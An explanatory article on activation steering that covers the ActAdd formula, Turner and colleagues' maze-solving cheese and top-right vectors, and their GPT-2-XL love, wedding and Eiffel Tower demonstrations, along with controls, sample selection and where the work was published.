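# Activation steering: from forum demonstrations to peer-reviewed methods

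## What does adding an activation vector to a model do?

Activation steering changes the output of a trained neural network by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the values the network computes between input and output. It does not change the network's stored parameters. Researchers have mostly applied the technique to language models, the networks behind chatbots, to shift the topic or tone of the text. In 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers posted demonstrations on two web forums, while several academic groups were publishing closely related methods.

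Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, formally described the forum group's version of the method, which they call activation addition, or ActAdd. Leech, MacDiarmid, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *ActAdd*, the forum announcement of that paper, dropped the earlier name "algebraic value editing" because it was more theory-laden. The vgel.me blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* uses the term "control vector", following an October 2023 paper. All three names refer to much the same arithmetic.

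### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The tokenizer for GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, usually attaches the preceding space to a word, so " weddings" with a space in front is one token, while "Weddings" without one is three (W, edd, ings). This matters when making a steering vector because the number of tokens in a prompt determines how many positions have something to add.

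The model first swaps each token for a vector from a lookup table. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, this vector holds 1,600 numbers. The vector then goes through 48 layers, each with two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at "dogs" comes to depend on the "love" before it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and ActAdd changes its value just before a given layer.

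After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the values it computes for each input.

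### The operation

ActAdd needs two short prompts that differ mainly in the property to be steered, such as "Love" and "Hate". With these in hand the whole method fits on one line:

$$h' = h + c\,\big(h(p_+) - h(p_-)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream that the user's prompt produces just before a chosen layer $l$. The prompt $p_+$ expresses the wanted property, and $p_-$ expresses its opposite or something neutral. The terms $h(p_+)$ and $h(p_-)$ are the same model's residual streams for those two prompts, recorded before the same layer. Their difference is the steering vector. The coefficient $c$ sets its strength, and layer $l$ receives $h'$ in place of $h$.

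Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both are the same length, run the model on each, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can compute this vector once, in advance. When the user's prompt arrives, they run the model up to layer $l$, add the scaled vector, and run the remaining layers as usual.

Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" removes much of what the two prompts share and leaves what sets them apart. The activations for "Love" also reflect that the input is a single capitalised English word near the start of a text, and most of that is equally true of "Hate". Turner and colleagues found that "Love" was ineffective when they subtracted only the activations for spaces. In their published example, the steered model continued to insult the reader.

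### A worked example with one number per position

The same paper works through a toy case with invented figures, in which every position holds one number instead of 1,600. The user's prompt, "I love dogs", has four positions because the tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker before the three words. The steering prompt, " wedding", has two positions, the marker and the word. Their values before layer 6 are −10 and +36, which together form the steering vector.

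| Value before layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Added, coefficient 1 | −10 | +36 | – | – |
| Steered run, coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Added, coefficient 2 | −20 | +72 | – | – |
| Steered run, coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

The value for " wedding" is added to the value for "I" only because both are in second position. At this point, the values for "love" and "dogs" are unchanged. From layer 6 onwards, however, attention at those positions draws on the altered values, and in the toy case with coefficient 1, the final value at "dogs" is 15 instead of 12. The model predicts the next word from that last position, so a change at the front of the prompt can affect the continuation even though nothing was added at the last position directly.

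The −10 at the start marker is slightly misleading. Attention runs only backwards and nothing comes before the marker, so its value is the same for both prompts. With a real contrast pair, the subtraction would cancel it to zero. The −10 remains here only because the example leaves the negative prompt empty, which amounts to setting $h(p_-)$ to zero.

### Where to add, and how much

The formula doesn't specify which layer to use. Turner and colleagues searched for good settings by trial and error, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20. They report that middle layers work best, but the best layer varied with the content. Their love vector had the strongest effect at layer 6, while a more abstract vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. A vector recorded before one layer is normally added before that same layer.

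The effect also depends on where the vector is added. A steering vector usually covers fewer positions than the user's prompt, so it has to line up with some part of the prompt. The researchers added it at the front in their paper's experiments. Adding it further along gave a stronger effect, but adding it at the very last position reliably broke the syntax of the text that followed. They guess that the model then cannot integrate the change through attention before it must produce a word. Inference-time intervention, an academic method from the same year, instead adds its vector at every position.

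Making the coefficient negative is arithmetically the same as swapping the two prompts, but whether this also reverses the behaviour has to be tested. A large enough coefficient ruins the output, and the threshold differs from vector to vector.

It is not obvious that activation steering should work, because GPT-2-XL was not trained with such additions, and adding arbitrary values to an ordinary program's memory while it runs would normally crash it or produce nonsense. Turner and colleagues favour the explanation that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On that view, moving the activations along a feature's direction strengthens that feature and leaves most else unchanged. Steering experiments are some evidence for this view, but researchers disagree about how much.

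### How this differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the model's input. A user who wants the model to talk about weddings writes "talk about weddings", and the model processes those tokens like any others. A token is either present or absent, whereas an activation vector's coefficient can take any value. Vectors can also be added and subtracted in ways that typed text can't, such as adding three times the vector for " wedding" minus three times the vector for a space to the activations at the word "I". The two methods are related, because feeding a prompt's token vectors into an otherwise empty network before the first layer, with coefficient 1, is the same as running the prompt.

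Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, and a single update can change every weight in the model. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model exactly. It also needs only forward passes, which take less memory and computation than training. However, steering requires recording and modifying activations, which commercial APIs generally do not allow. Turner and colleagues also doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

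Steering can make the same kind of change to a model as fine-tuning. Many network layers add a constant vector, called a bias, to their output. Turner and colleagues liken their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", and a fixed vector added at every position could be stored in the model as a real bias. Their method still differs from fine-tuning in that it finds the vector by subtracting activations instead of by training.

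### Measures that recur

Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k \log p(t_k)\big)$, where $p(t_k)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Steering researchers often report a ratio, the perplexity of the steered model divided by that of the unsteered one. Below 1, steering has made the text more predictable to the model. If steering raises the average log-probability by 0.1, the ratio is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. (Turner and colleagues print the minus sign outside the exponential, which would make every ratio negative; it belongs inside.)

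A ratio below 1 on wedding text is weak evidence by itself, since a model that only repeated wedding words might also achieve it. Researchers also need the ratio on unrelated text, where a rise would point to an unintended, or off-target, effect. The ratio also depends on which tokens are included in the average. Turner and colleagues exclude predictions at the positions they directly altered. This is defensible because the model does not use those predictions when it continues a longer prompt, but it leaves the most disturbed part of the output out of the score. Papers also use perplexity to grade the fluency of generated text, by measuring how well a second model predicts it.

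An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. For example, dropping "Hate" and keeping "Love" is an ablation of the contrast pair. In research on the inner mechanisms of networks, the word often has the narrower meaning of switching off a component, such as an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part).

A random-vector control replaces the steering vector with random numbers. Turner and colleagues drew these numbers from a normal distribution and rescaled them to match the steering vector's length at each position. If the random vector changed the output in the same way, the content of the contrast pair could not be the cause. Matching the length is essential because a tiny random vector would do nothing, which would make any steering vector seem effective by comparison.

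### Where the work appeared

LessWrong is a public web forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The Alignment Forum, launched in 2018 by the same team, is a more selective site for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human values. According to its 2021 page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Anyone else's submission enters a queue and, under the forum's rules, gets a decision within three days, but it is already public on LessWrong in the meantime. The forum therefore mostly vets people and topics. After publication, readers vote and comment. The GPT-2-XL post had 439 points and 98 comments in a later listing on the LessWrong profile of lisathiergart, one of its authors. The score reflects the approval of a particular readership, whose members can vote without checking the experiments.

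In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one participant objected that promotion to membership is not a public process. Someone who helped set up the site replied that researchers had almost unanimously ruled out joining an open forum because they expected the quality to be low.

arXiv is a server for preprints, papers that their authors make public without waiting for a journal or conference. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but they do not referee it. Authors can post revised versions, and the old ones remain available.

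Formal peer review in this field happens mainly at conferences. NeurIPS and ICLR cover machine learning, and ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers language processing. All three send each submission to several reviewers who are not told the authors' names, let the authors respond, and leave the decision to more senior researchers. OpenReview is a website that conferences use to run this process. ICLR publishes submissions and reviews there while reviewing is under way, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. ACL collects its reviews through a shared service, ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers ask for missing comparisons and question weak claims, but seldom rerun the experiments.

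### Timeline

- **March 2023:** Turner's group posts its steering experiments on a maze-solving network.
- **May 2023:** The group posts its results on GPT-2-XL.
- **June 2023:** Academic researchers release inference-time intervention on arXiv.
- **August 2023:** The activation addition paper appears on arXiv.
- **October 2023:** Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere publish *Representation Engineering*.
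- **December 2023:** A preprint introduces contrastive activation addition, which averages over many contrast pairs.
- **August 2024:** ACL presents the contrastive activation addition paper and gives it an award.
- **2025–2026:** Benchmarks compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on shared tasks.

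## What did the maze-solving experiments of March 2023 show?

Before turning to language models, Turner and a small team tested vector arithmetic on a network that guides a cartoon mouse through a maze. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) described a vector that made the mouse ignore its cheese. On 31 March, *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) added a second vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner. In October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) turned the posts into a paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, with more measurements. Its six authors include four of the five people who worked on the first post.

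### Why the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a trained system skilfully pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It is a policy network, meaning one that chooses actions. It takes a 64×64 picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right or staying put. It has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel.

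During training, the network received a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so moving up and right was a good way to begin every training maze. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes reaches it and sometimes walks past it towards the top-right corner. In some mazes it settles somewhere else.

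Going to the corner region would not have been enough in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. Turner therefore argued that the network had learned several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others. He expected this based on shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms goals, and said he would not have tried the project without it.

To see what influences whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, the team looked at mazes with a decision square, the fork where the two routes split. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted with 83.3% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Guessing "yes" every time would have been 69.1% accurate.

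The formula used four distances. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the top-right corner, when it was few steps from the fork, and when it was close to the fork in a straight line, ignoring walls. The straight-line effect interested the team because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximises reward. The fourth distance, from the fork to the corner region, had the opposite effect from what they expected.

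A reader warned that when features are correlated, as these distances are, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading. The team redid the analysis in April and concluded that the fourth distance was a statistical artefact, while the other three kept their signs. The paper uses only those three and reports 82.4% accuracy on a new set of mazes, compared with a baseline of 71.4%. Its evidence for the straight-line effect is fairly weak. Removing the straight-line distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and when Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different cheese region, the coefficient was zero in three of them and positive in one.

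### The cheese vector

The team made and used the cheese vector as follows:

1. With the mouse on its starting square, they drew the same maze twice, once with the cheese and once without.
2. They ran the network on both pictures and recorded its 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through (128 channels, each a 16×16 grid).
3. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese. The difference is the cheese vector.
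4. At every later position of the mouse, they ran the network on the real picture, cheese included, subtracted the vector at that layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

They picked the layer by trying the subtraction at every available one and keeping the one that looked interesting.

It might seem that this must work, since taking away the difference that the cheese makes should leave the activations for a maze without cheese. Writing $x$ for the mouse's current position and $x_0$ for its starting square, the altered activations are

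$$h'(x) = h_{\text{cheese}}(x) - \big(h_{\text{cheese}}(x_0) - h_{\text{none}}(x_0)\big)$$

When $x = x_0$, this reduces to $h_{\text{none}}(x_0)$, as if the cheese were gone. But the team used one fixed vector for the whole maze, and at other positions the terms may not cancel.

They may still nearly cancel, because convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture. Halfway through the network, the activations around the cheese therefore probably depend little on a distant mouse. One reader made the related argument that subtracting the difference between the two pictures themselves would erase the cheese, and expected the same at later layers for as long as the network was still mostly decoding the image. A language model is a harder case, because attention lets any earlier position affect a later one.

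The team tested the subtraction on 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Most of the lost probability went to the route towards the corner and little to other moves, so the mouse could still find its way around.

As a control, the team also added a random vector of similar magnitude. This made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, rather than making it avoid the cheese. They illustrated this with a picture of one maze and gave no numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

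The researchers first supposed that the vector represented a general appetite for cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse keener, but it changed almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead represents the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only repeat information the network already had.

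If this explanation is right, a vector should work in another maze that has the cheese in the same spot. The vector from maze 0 did nothing in maze 3, but it worked in maze 795, which has different walls and the cheese in the same position. Vectors also often transferred when the cheese was within two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector should also have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The two gave practically identical behaviour in maze 12 but not in maze 7, and Mini and colleagues call hiding the cheese an important approximation, not a full explanation.

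Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, each with a different size of cheese region. Turner had examined only one of them when he predicted, with 80% confidence, that the subtraction would visibly work on at least 7 of the other 14. He judged by eye that it worked on 13, although one of these was ambiguous because its mouse rarely sought cheese even without the subtraction. The exception was the network trained with cheese always in the corner square, which never went out of its way for cheese. In one maze, adding the vector to the network with a 6×6 region did increase cheese-seeking, which does not obviously follow from Grietzer's explanation.

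### The top-right vector

A sceptical teammate told Turner that if the method were general, he should be able to find more than one vector for the maze. Turner had already tried and failed to find others in January. This time his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

Grietzer had noticed that the corner attracts the mouse more strongly when an open path leads all the way to it. Turner therefore compared the original maze with a copy in which he had opened such a path, leaving the mouse and the cheese where they were. The top-right vector is the copy's activations minus the original's, at the same layer as before. (The formula in the paper's main text has the two mazes the other way round, but its appendix matches the post.)

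In maze 0, the mouse normally stops well short of the corner, but adding the vector sent it all the way there. A coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and a coefficient of 1 had a strong one. Raising it to 5 or 10 made little further difference, and at 20 the mouse tended to go down or left. In maze 1, which is small, the vector had no effect. Vectors did not always transfer well between mazes. The vector from maze 0 worked well in maze 2, but one from maze 1 drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze.

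Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Mini and colleagues found the same result across 100 mazes and also confirmed that adding the cheese vector does not increase cheese-seeking. So in this network, a vector that changes behaviour may have no effect when its sign is reversed.

Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, and got both effects. This excited him because vectors that combine freely would allow a very large number of adjustments to one model. The paper's appendix makes the weaker claim that the two vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

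### Steering with a single activation

Both vectors can change thousands of activations at once. To find out which ones mattered, Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector altered. He found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly reduced the cheese's influence and had no other visible effect.

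Since the channel's 16×16 grid corresponds to positions in the maze, Turner guessed that moving the positive value would redirect the mouse. He set one activation to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching place in the maze. The team had tuned the +5.5 by hand on maze 0, and it was far above the usual value at the cheese, which is about 0.6.

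The technique worked best when the target was in the upper part of the maze. When a reader asked for success rates in the largest mazes, Turner had not measured them, but he guessed that using around eleven activations would work about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

The team looked through all 128 channels by eye and found eleven, including channel 55, whose values change with the cheese's position. If these channels carry only that position, replacing their values with those from another maze should not affect the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should affect it when the cheese is somewhere else. The team tested this on 30 mazes, with eleven randomly chosen channels for comparison, and measured the average change in the action probabilities.

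| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But the difference was small, and replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese was in the same place. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were right. The team suspected that they had picked unusually influential channels. A reader added that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

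### Belief or motivation?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". Another reader asked why it was not the network's belief about where the cheese is. Such a belief should change when the cheese moves, and channel 55 does. On this interpretation, Turner's edit gives the network a false location for the cheese without changing its pursuit of cheese.

Grietzer answered that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to start different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. Turner answered that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that normally tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing where the network registers cheese changes its motivation.

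The reader agreed that motivation must be built from simpler parts but thought the distinction mattered for control. If an agent can make complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to tell which false belief would make it do a given kind of task, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. Editing its values might work better. Turner agreed that redirecting an advanced AI in this way was impractical and said he was more interested in how training forms goals.

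The cheese experiments mostly fit the reader's interpretation. The vector transfers when the cheese is in the same place, subtracting it usually resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it does little, as one would expect of a signal about location. The top-right vector is harder to classify. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the "priority" of going to the corner, but it comes from a maze with an extra open path, so it might instead give the network information about a path that isn't there.

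### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

In the first post, the team also proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, a name they later dropped. The conjecture is that people can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining, using methods about as simple as the cheese vector. Their example was a "niceness vector" for a language model, taken from prompts that lead to nice and not-nice answers.

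Turner published his credences, meaning the probabilities he gave to three more specific claims, and how they had moved during the project.

| Claim about the method | Early in the project | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, more elaborate edit that hid obstacles from a game-playing network | 70% | 40% | 60% |
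| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without further training | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The Atari and language-model credences fell on 4 March because attempts to find other vectors for the maze had failed. All three credences rose five days later, after new results that included the top-right vector. Turner had also learned of related work, which contributed to the rise for language models.

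Even the language-model claim is weaker than the conjecture, which is about deep changes. Turner wrote at the time that whether the method would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question. After Anthropic's steered chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, drew wide attention in 2024, he claimed credit for the prediction in a comment. He described the original 60% as his credence that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models, which is a looser claim than the one he had written down.

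The maze experiments give the conjecture only limited support. Cheese is a conspicuous object, and it is much easier to make two pictures that differ only in the cheese than to find two prompts that differ only in niceness or honesty. The team acknowledged that the cheese vector might be mostly a neat trick for settings with one obvious feature that affects decisions. They wrote "Probably not. But maybe." about the prospect of simply subtracting deception from a model.

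Turner ended his second post by asking readers to predict the results of the team's experiments on GPT-2, which were already under way. The team would decide by "qualitative judgment" whether a vector had worked.

### What changed in the paper

Mini and colleagues measured several effects that the posts had mainly shown in pictures. They repeated the channel-replacement test at decision squares only, which addresses the complaint about averaging. Across 200 mazes, substituting values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is clearer evidence than the March table, though the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

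The forum announcement, *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), concentrates on new measurements of retargeting, the team's word for sending the mouse to a chosen square. For each target, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

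Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$. On 13×13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates, since a score of 0.647 for a target ten steps away means the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of getting there without a stray move, though it might still arrive after pauses or wrong turns.

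Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. They also found that retargeting was less likely to succeed the further the target was from the usual route to the top-right corner, which supports the impression reported in March.

The main text of the paper leaves out the conjecture, the credences and the random-vector control, and replaces the vocabulary of shard theory with "multiple, context-dependent goals". It still uses the language of motivation, referring to the network's "motivational API", a set of internal controls over its goals. The reader's question about belief therefore also applies to the paper, whose appendix argues that subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a location.

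Mini and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 12 October 2023. The arXiv record lists only that version and no conference or journal, so it contains no evidence that the paper passed peer review.

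## What did the GPT-2-XL post demonstrate, and how did it test itself?

In May 2023, Turner's team published the GPT-2-XL results that it had asked readers to predict. The post starts with sample texts in which a vector made from a pair of short prompts changed the tone or topic of the model's writing. It then covers failed attempts and tests of less interesting explanations, for example that any large disturbance would have the same effect, or that the vector simply acts as an extra word in the prompt.

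### Love, weddings and the Eiffel Tower

The team first subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you're a coward", while the steered model continued with "you're a wonderful person" and then wrote about wanting to be with the reader.

The wedding demonstration subtracted the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" and added the result before layer 20 with a coefficient of 4. The prompt was "I went up to my friend and said". All three steered samples that the team printed mentioned weddings, and none of the ordinary ones did. The word "weddings" appears in both sentences but doesn't cancel, because the subtraction goes position by position and "do not" pushes the word two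 places later in the negative sentence. Two of the steered texts contained close copies of the phrase "talk about weddings", which puzzled the team because it expected information about individual words to have faded by layer 20.

In the third example, the team tried to change a fact. They subtracted "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result before layer 24 with a coefficient of 10. Given the prompt "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to", the ordinary model named Paris in all three samples. The steered model named the Vatican, then Florence (followed by a remark about Rome), then the French Quarter of New Orleans. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) print only the Vatican sample in *Activation Addition*, the August version of their paper, and compare the vector to ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights. Together,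 the three samples suggest that the vector had a looser effect, moving the model away from Paris and towards things associated with Rome. Slightly different wordings of the two sentences worked much less well, and the team could not identify why.

Another vector shows how literal the effect could be. The team wanted the model to avoid describing injuries, so it subtracted "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt". But when the prompt described a rock flying towards a child, the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about", and a few sentences later it wrote about people who were "still hurting".

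### How the team chose its examples

For each demonstration, the team generated three texts with steering and three without, and showed the pair it found most compelling. For the example at the top of the post, it chose from thirty. In that example, the ordinary model completes "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model writes "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team said it wanted a striking change without profanity, and that three samples would have been enough if it had allowed swearing.

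The number of pairs sampled matters a good deal. If one pair in ten were this striking, a researcher would find at least one among three pairs 27% of the time, and among thirty pairs 96% of the time. So the opening example shows that such a change can happen, but not how often. Choosing a pair also means choosing the unsteered text, and a nastier insult makes the compliment look more impressive. Turner and colleagues reuse this pair in the first table of the August paper, where they describe all their completions as coming from samples of three, although according to the post this one came from thirty.

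The researchers also took several precautions, which they set out in the paper's appendix:

- They fixed the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token before the experiments began.
- They used the same random seed throughout and later checked that the results held up on two others.
- Grietzer, who did not know their settings, tuned the unmodified model independently and arrived at different values. All the demonstrations also worked with his settings, and the team found them more impressive.
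- Of the twelve vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, they dropped only one because its first three samples were poor.

These precautions make it unlikely that the demonstrations depend on one lucky seed or one odd setting, but they don't cover the search for the vectors. The researchers tried different prompt pairs, layers and coefficients until something worked. They acknowledge that their statistics on the layer and coefficient search are incomplete, so readers can't tell how many attempts failed for each success. GPT-2-XL was also the third model they tried. With the small and medium versions of GPT-2, they couldn't tell whether the steering was failing or the model was too weak to write sensible text.

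### Attempts that failed

The team searched for about an hour without finding a vector that would make the model speak French, though a forum reader later had some success. The team's published attempt subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle". The steered model's output stayed in English but included a word from the French prompt: "the 'appelle' is a mare".

Conditional instructions also failed. The team tried to make the model scream after the word "goose" by adding a sentence that described this rule and subtracting "I can say goose". Given a prompt about geese in New York's parks, the steered model produced threats and broken grammar. The team concluded that they could get a model to mention some of a vector's content, but not to follow a conditional instruction.

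The effect of very large coefficients was erratic. Added before layer 20 with a coefficient of 2,000, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector still gave readable text, although the printed sample is not noticeably angry. The wedding vector from the demonstration ruined the text at the same layer with a coefficient of only 100. The first result is partly due to GPT-2 rescaling the residual stream to a standard length each time a part of a layer uses it. Once the vector is much larger than everything else at a position, increasing it further changes little. But this does not explain why 100 was too much for the wedding vector, and the team said it didn't know.

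Small details caused some failures. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well with a coefficient of 10, but " anger" minus "calm", in lower case and with a space before the first word, had little effect.

### Is the vector just large?

One possible reason for the lower-case failure is that this vector was simply too small. To check, the researchers divided the length of each steering vector by the length of the residual stream at the same position:

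$$\text{relative size at position } i = \frac{\lVert h_A^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert s^{(i)} \rVert}$$

Here $h_A^{(i)}$ is the steering vector and $s^{(i)}$ is the residual stream for the user's prompt, "I think you're". The lower-case vector was comparable in size to the residual stream, so its size could not explain the failure.

By the same measurement, the vector that did work was surprisingly long. With a coefficient of 1, it was about as long as the residual stream, so with a coefficient of 10 it was nearly ten times as long. Turner and colleagues estimate that around 90% of the content at the affected positions then comes from the vector and the rest from the user's prompt. However, the vector covers only two positions, "I" and "think". The positions for "you're" still hold their original values when layer 20 begins, which probably helps explain why the text stays coherent.

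As a control, the team added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, the text hardly changed. A coefficient of 10 is the fairer comparison, because the anger vector also needed 10. At that strength the output changed, and the model began to call Shrek "she", for example, but the text remained about as coherent as before.

The team also ran dozens of prompts with each kind of vector and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The anger vector changed the probabilities less than the random vector did, yet it visibly changed the tone of the text. This is good evidence that the anger vector's direction matters and not only its size. The evidence is limited to one steering vector, and the researchers judged the tone of the texts by reading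 them.

### Is it just an extra word?

A more serious possibility is that adding the vector for " weddings" has the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. The activations before layer 20 still contain some trace of the token's initial embedding, and that trace could account for the entire effect.

To test this, the team multiplied the difference between the lookup-table vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" by 10 and added it before layer 20. The texts were no angrier than usual. But lookup-table vectors are much shorter than the residual stream at layer 20, so this might have failed because the addition was too small. The team then recorded a vector before layer 2 and added it before layer 20. Some of the resulting texts were abusive, while others told the reader "you're a very nice person". Enlarging this vector about 2.9 times, to match the length of the usual one, made it more effective,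 but still less effective than the usual vector. The team inferred that layers 2 to 19 contribute to the steering effect. They did not report enlarging the lookup-table vector in the same way, so that part of the test is less conclusive.

This counts against the idea that the raw token vector is responsible. The steering vector could still act like a word that the model has already processed, because a word typed into the prompt also passes through the early layers before it reaches layer 20. When the team added the wedding vector at the last position of "I went up to my friend and said", the five most likely next tokens became "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". These make no sense after "said", but a reader pointed out that they are natural continuations of "wedding". This suggests that, at least at an altered position, the model behaves much as if it had just read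 that word.

### Adding only part of the vector

Turner also tried adding only some of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers. He gave a 75% probability that this would fail, because he expected that cutting off half of a vector would leave it pointing in an extremely different direction. The team kept the first 10%, 20% and so on, generated 100 texts for each of six prompts, and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". The number of wedding words mostly rose as they included more of the vector, though for one prompt it peaked at 70% and then fell.

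The gradual rise is less surprising than Turner thought. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its numbers, keeping a fraction $f$ of them leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is $\sqrt{f}$, or about 0.71 for half the numbers. Two random vectors with 1,600 numbers each typically have a cosine of only about 0.025 in absolute value. Half of the wedding vector therefore still points largely in the wedding direction. The team offered a similar explanation, in which later layers respond to the total along a direction like this, but called it "made-up and maybe-wrong". This explanation does not account for the peak at 70%, and the experiment is weak evidence about how steering works.

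### Perplexity on weddings and shipping

The team knew that amusing samples are weak evidence, so it also measured next-token probabilities. It first took the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a" and, before layer 16, added the vector for " weddings" minus the vector for a space, with a coefficient of 1. " wedding" became the most likely next token. The token " br", which usually began the word "bridal", became more than ten times as likely, while "game", "movie" and "conference" became less likely. Almost all of the KL divergence came from wedding-related tokens, and " wedding" alone contributed over 30 times as much as the next highest token.

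For a broader test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a one- or two-page summary of recent trends in the wedding industry and another about the shipping industry. They then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence of both summaries, with and without the vector. Testing sentences separately was sensible because most positions in a long text are far from the ones the vector alters, and averaging over them could hide the damage.

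They repeated this for all 48 layers. Adding the vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences at every layer except the first. Before layer 9, it also raised perplexity on the shipping sentences considerably, which suggests the model was predicting wedding words whatever the subject. Between layers 10 and 17, it made the wedding sentences easier to predict without making the shipping sentences harder. Wikipedia descriptions of Macedonia and a vegan banana bread recipe gave curves of the same shape as the shipping text.

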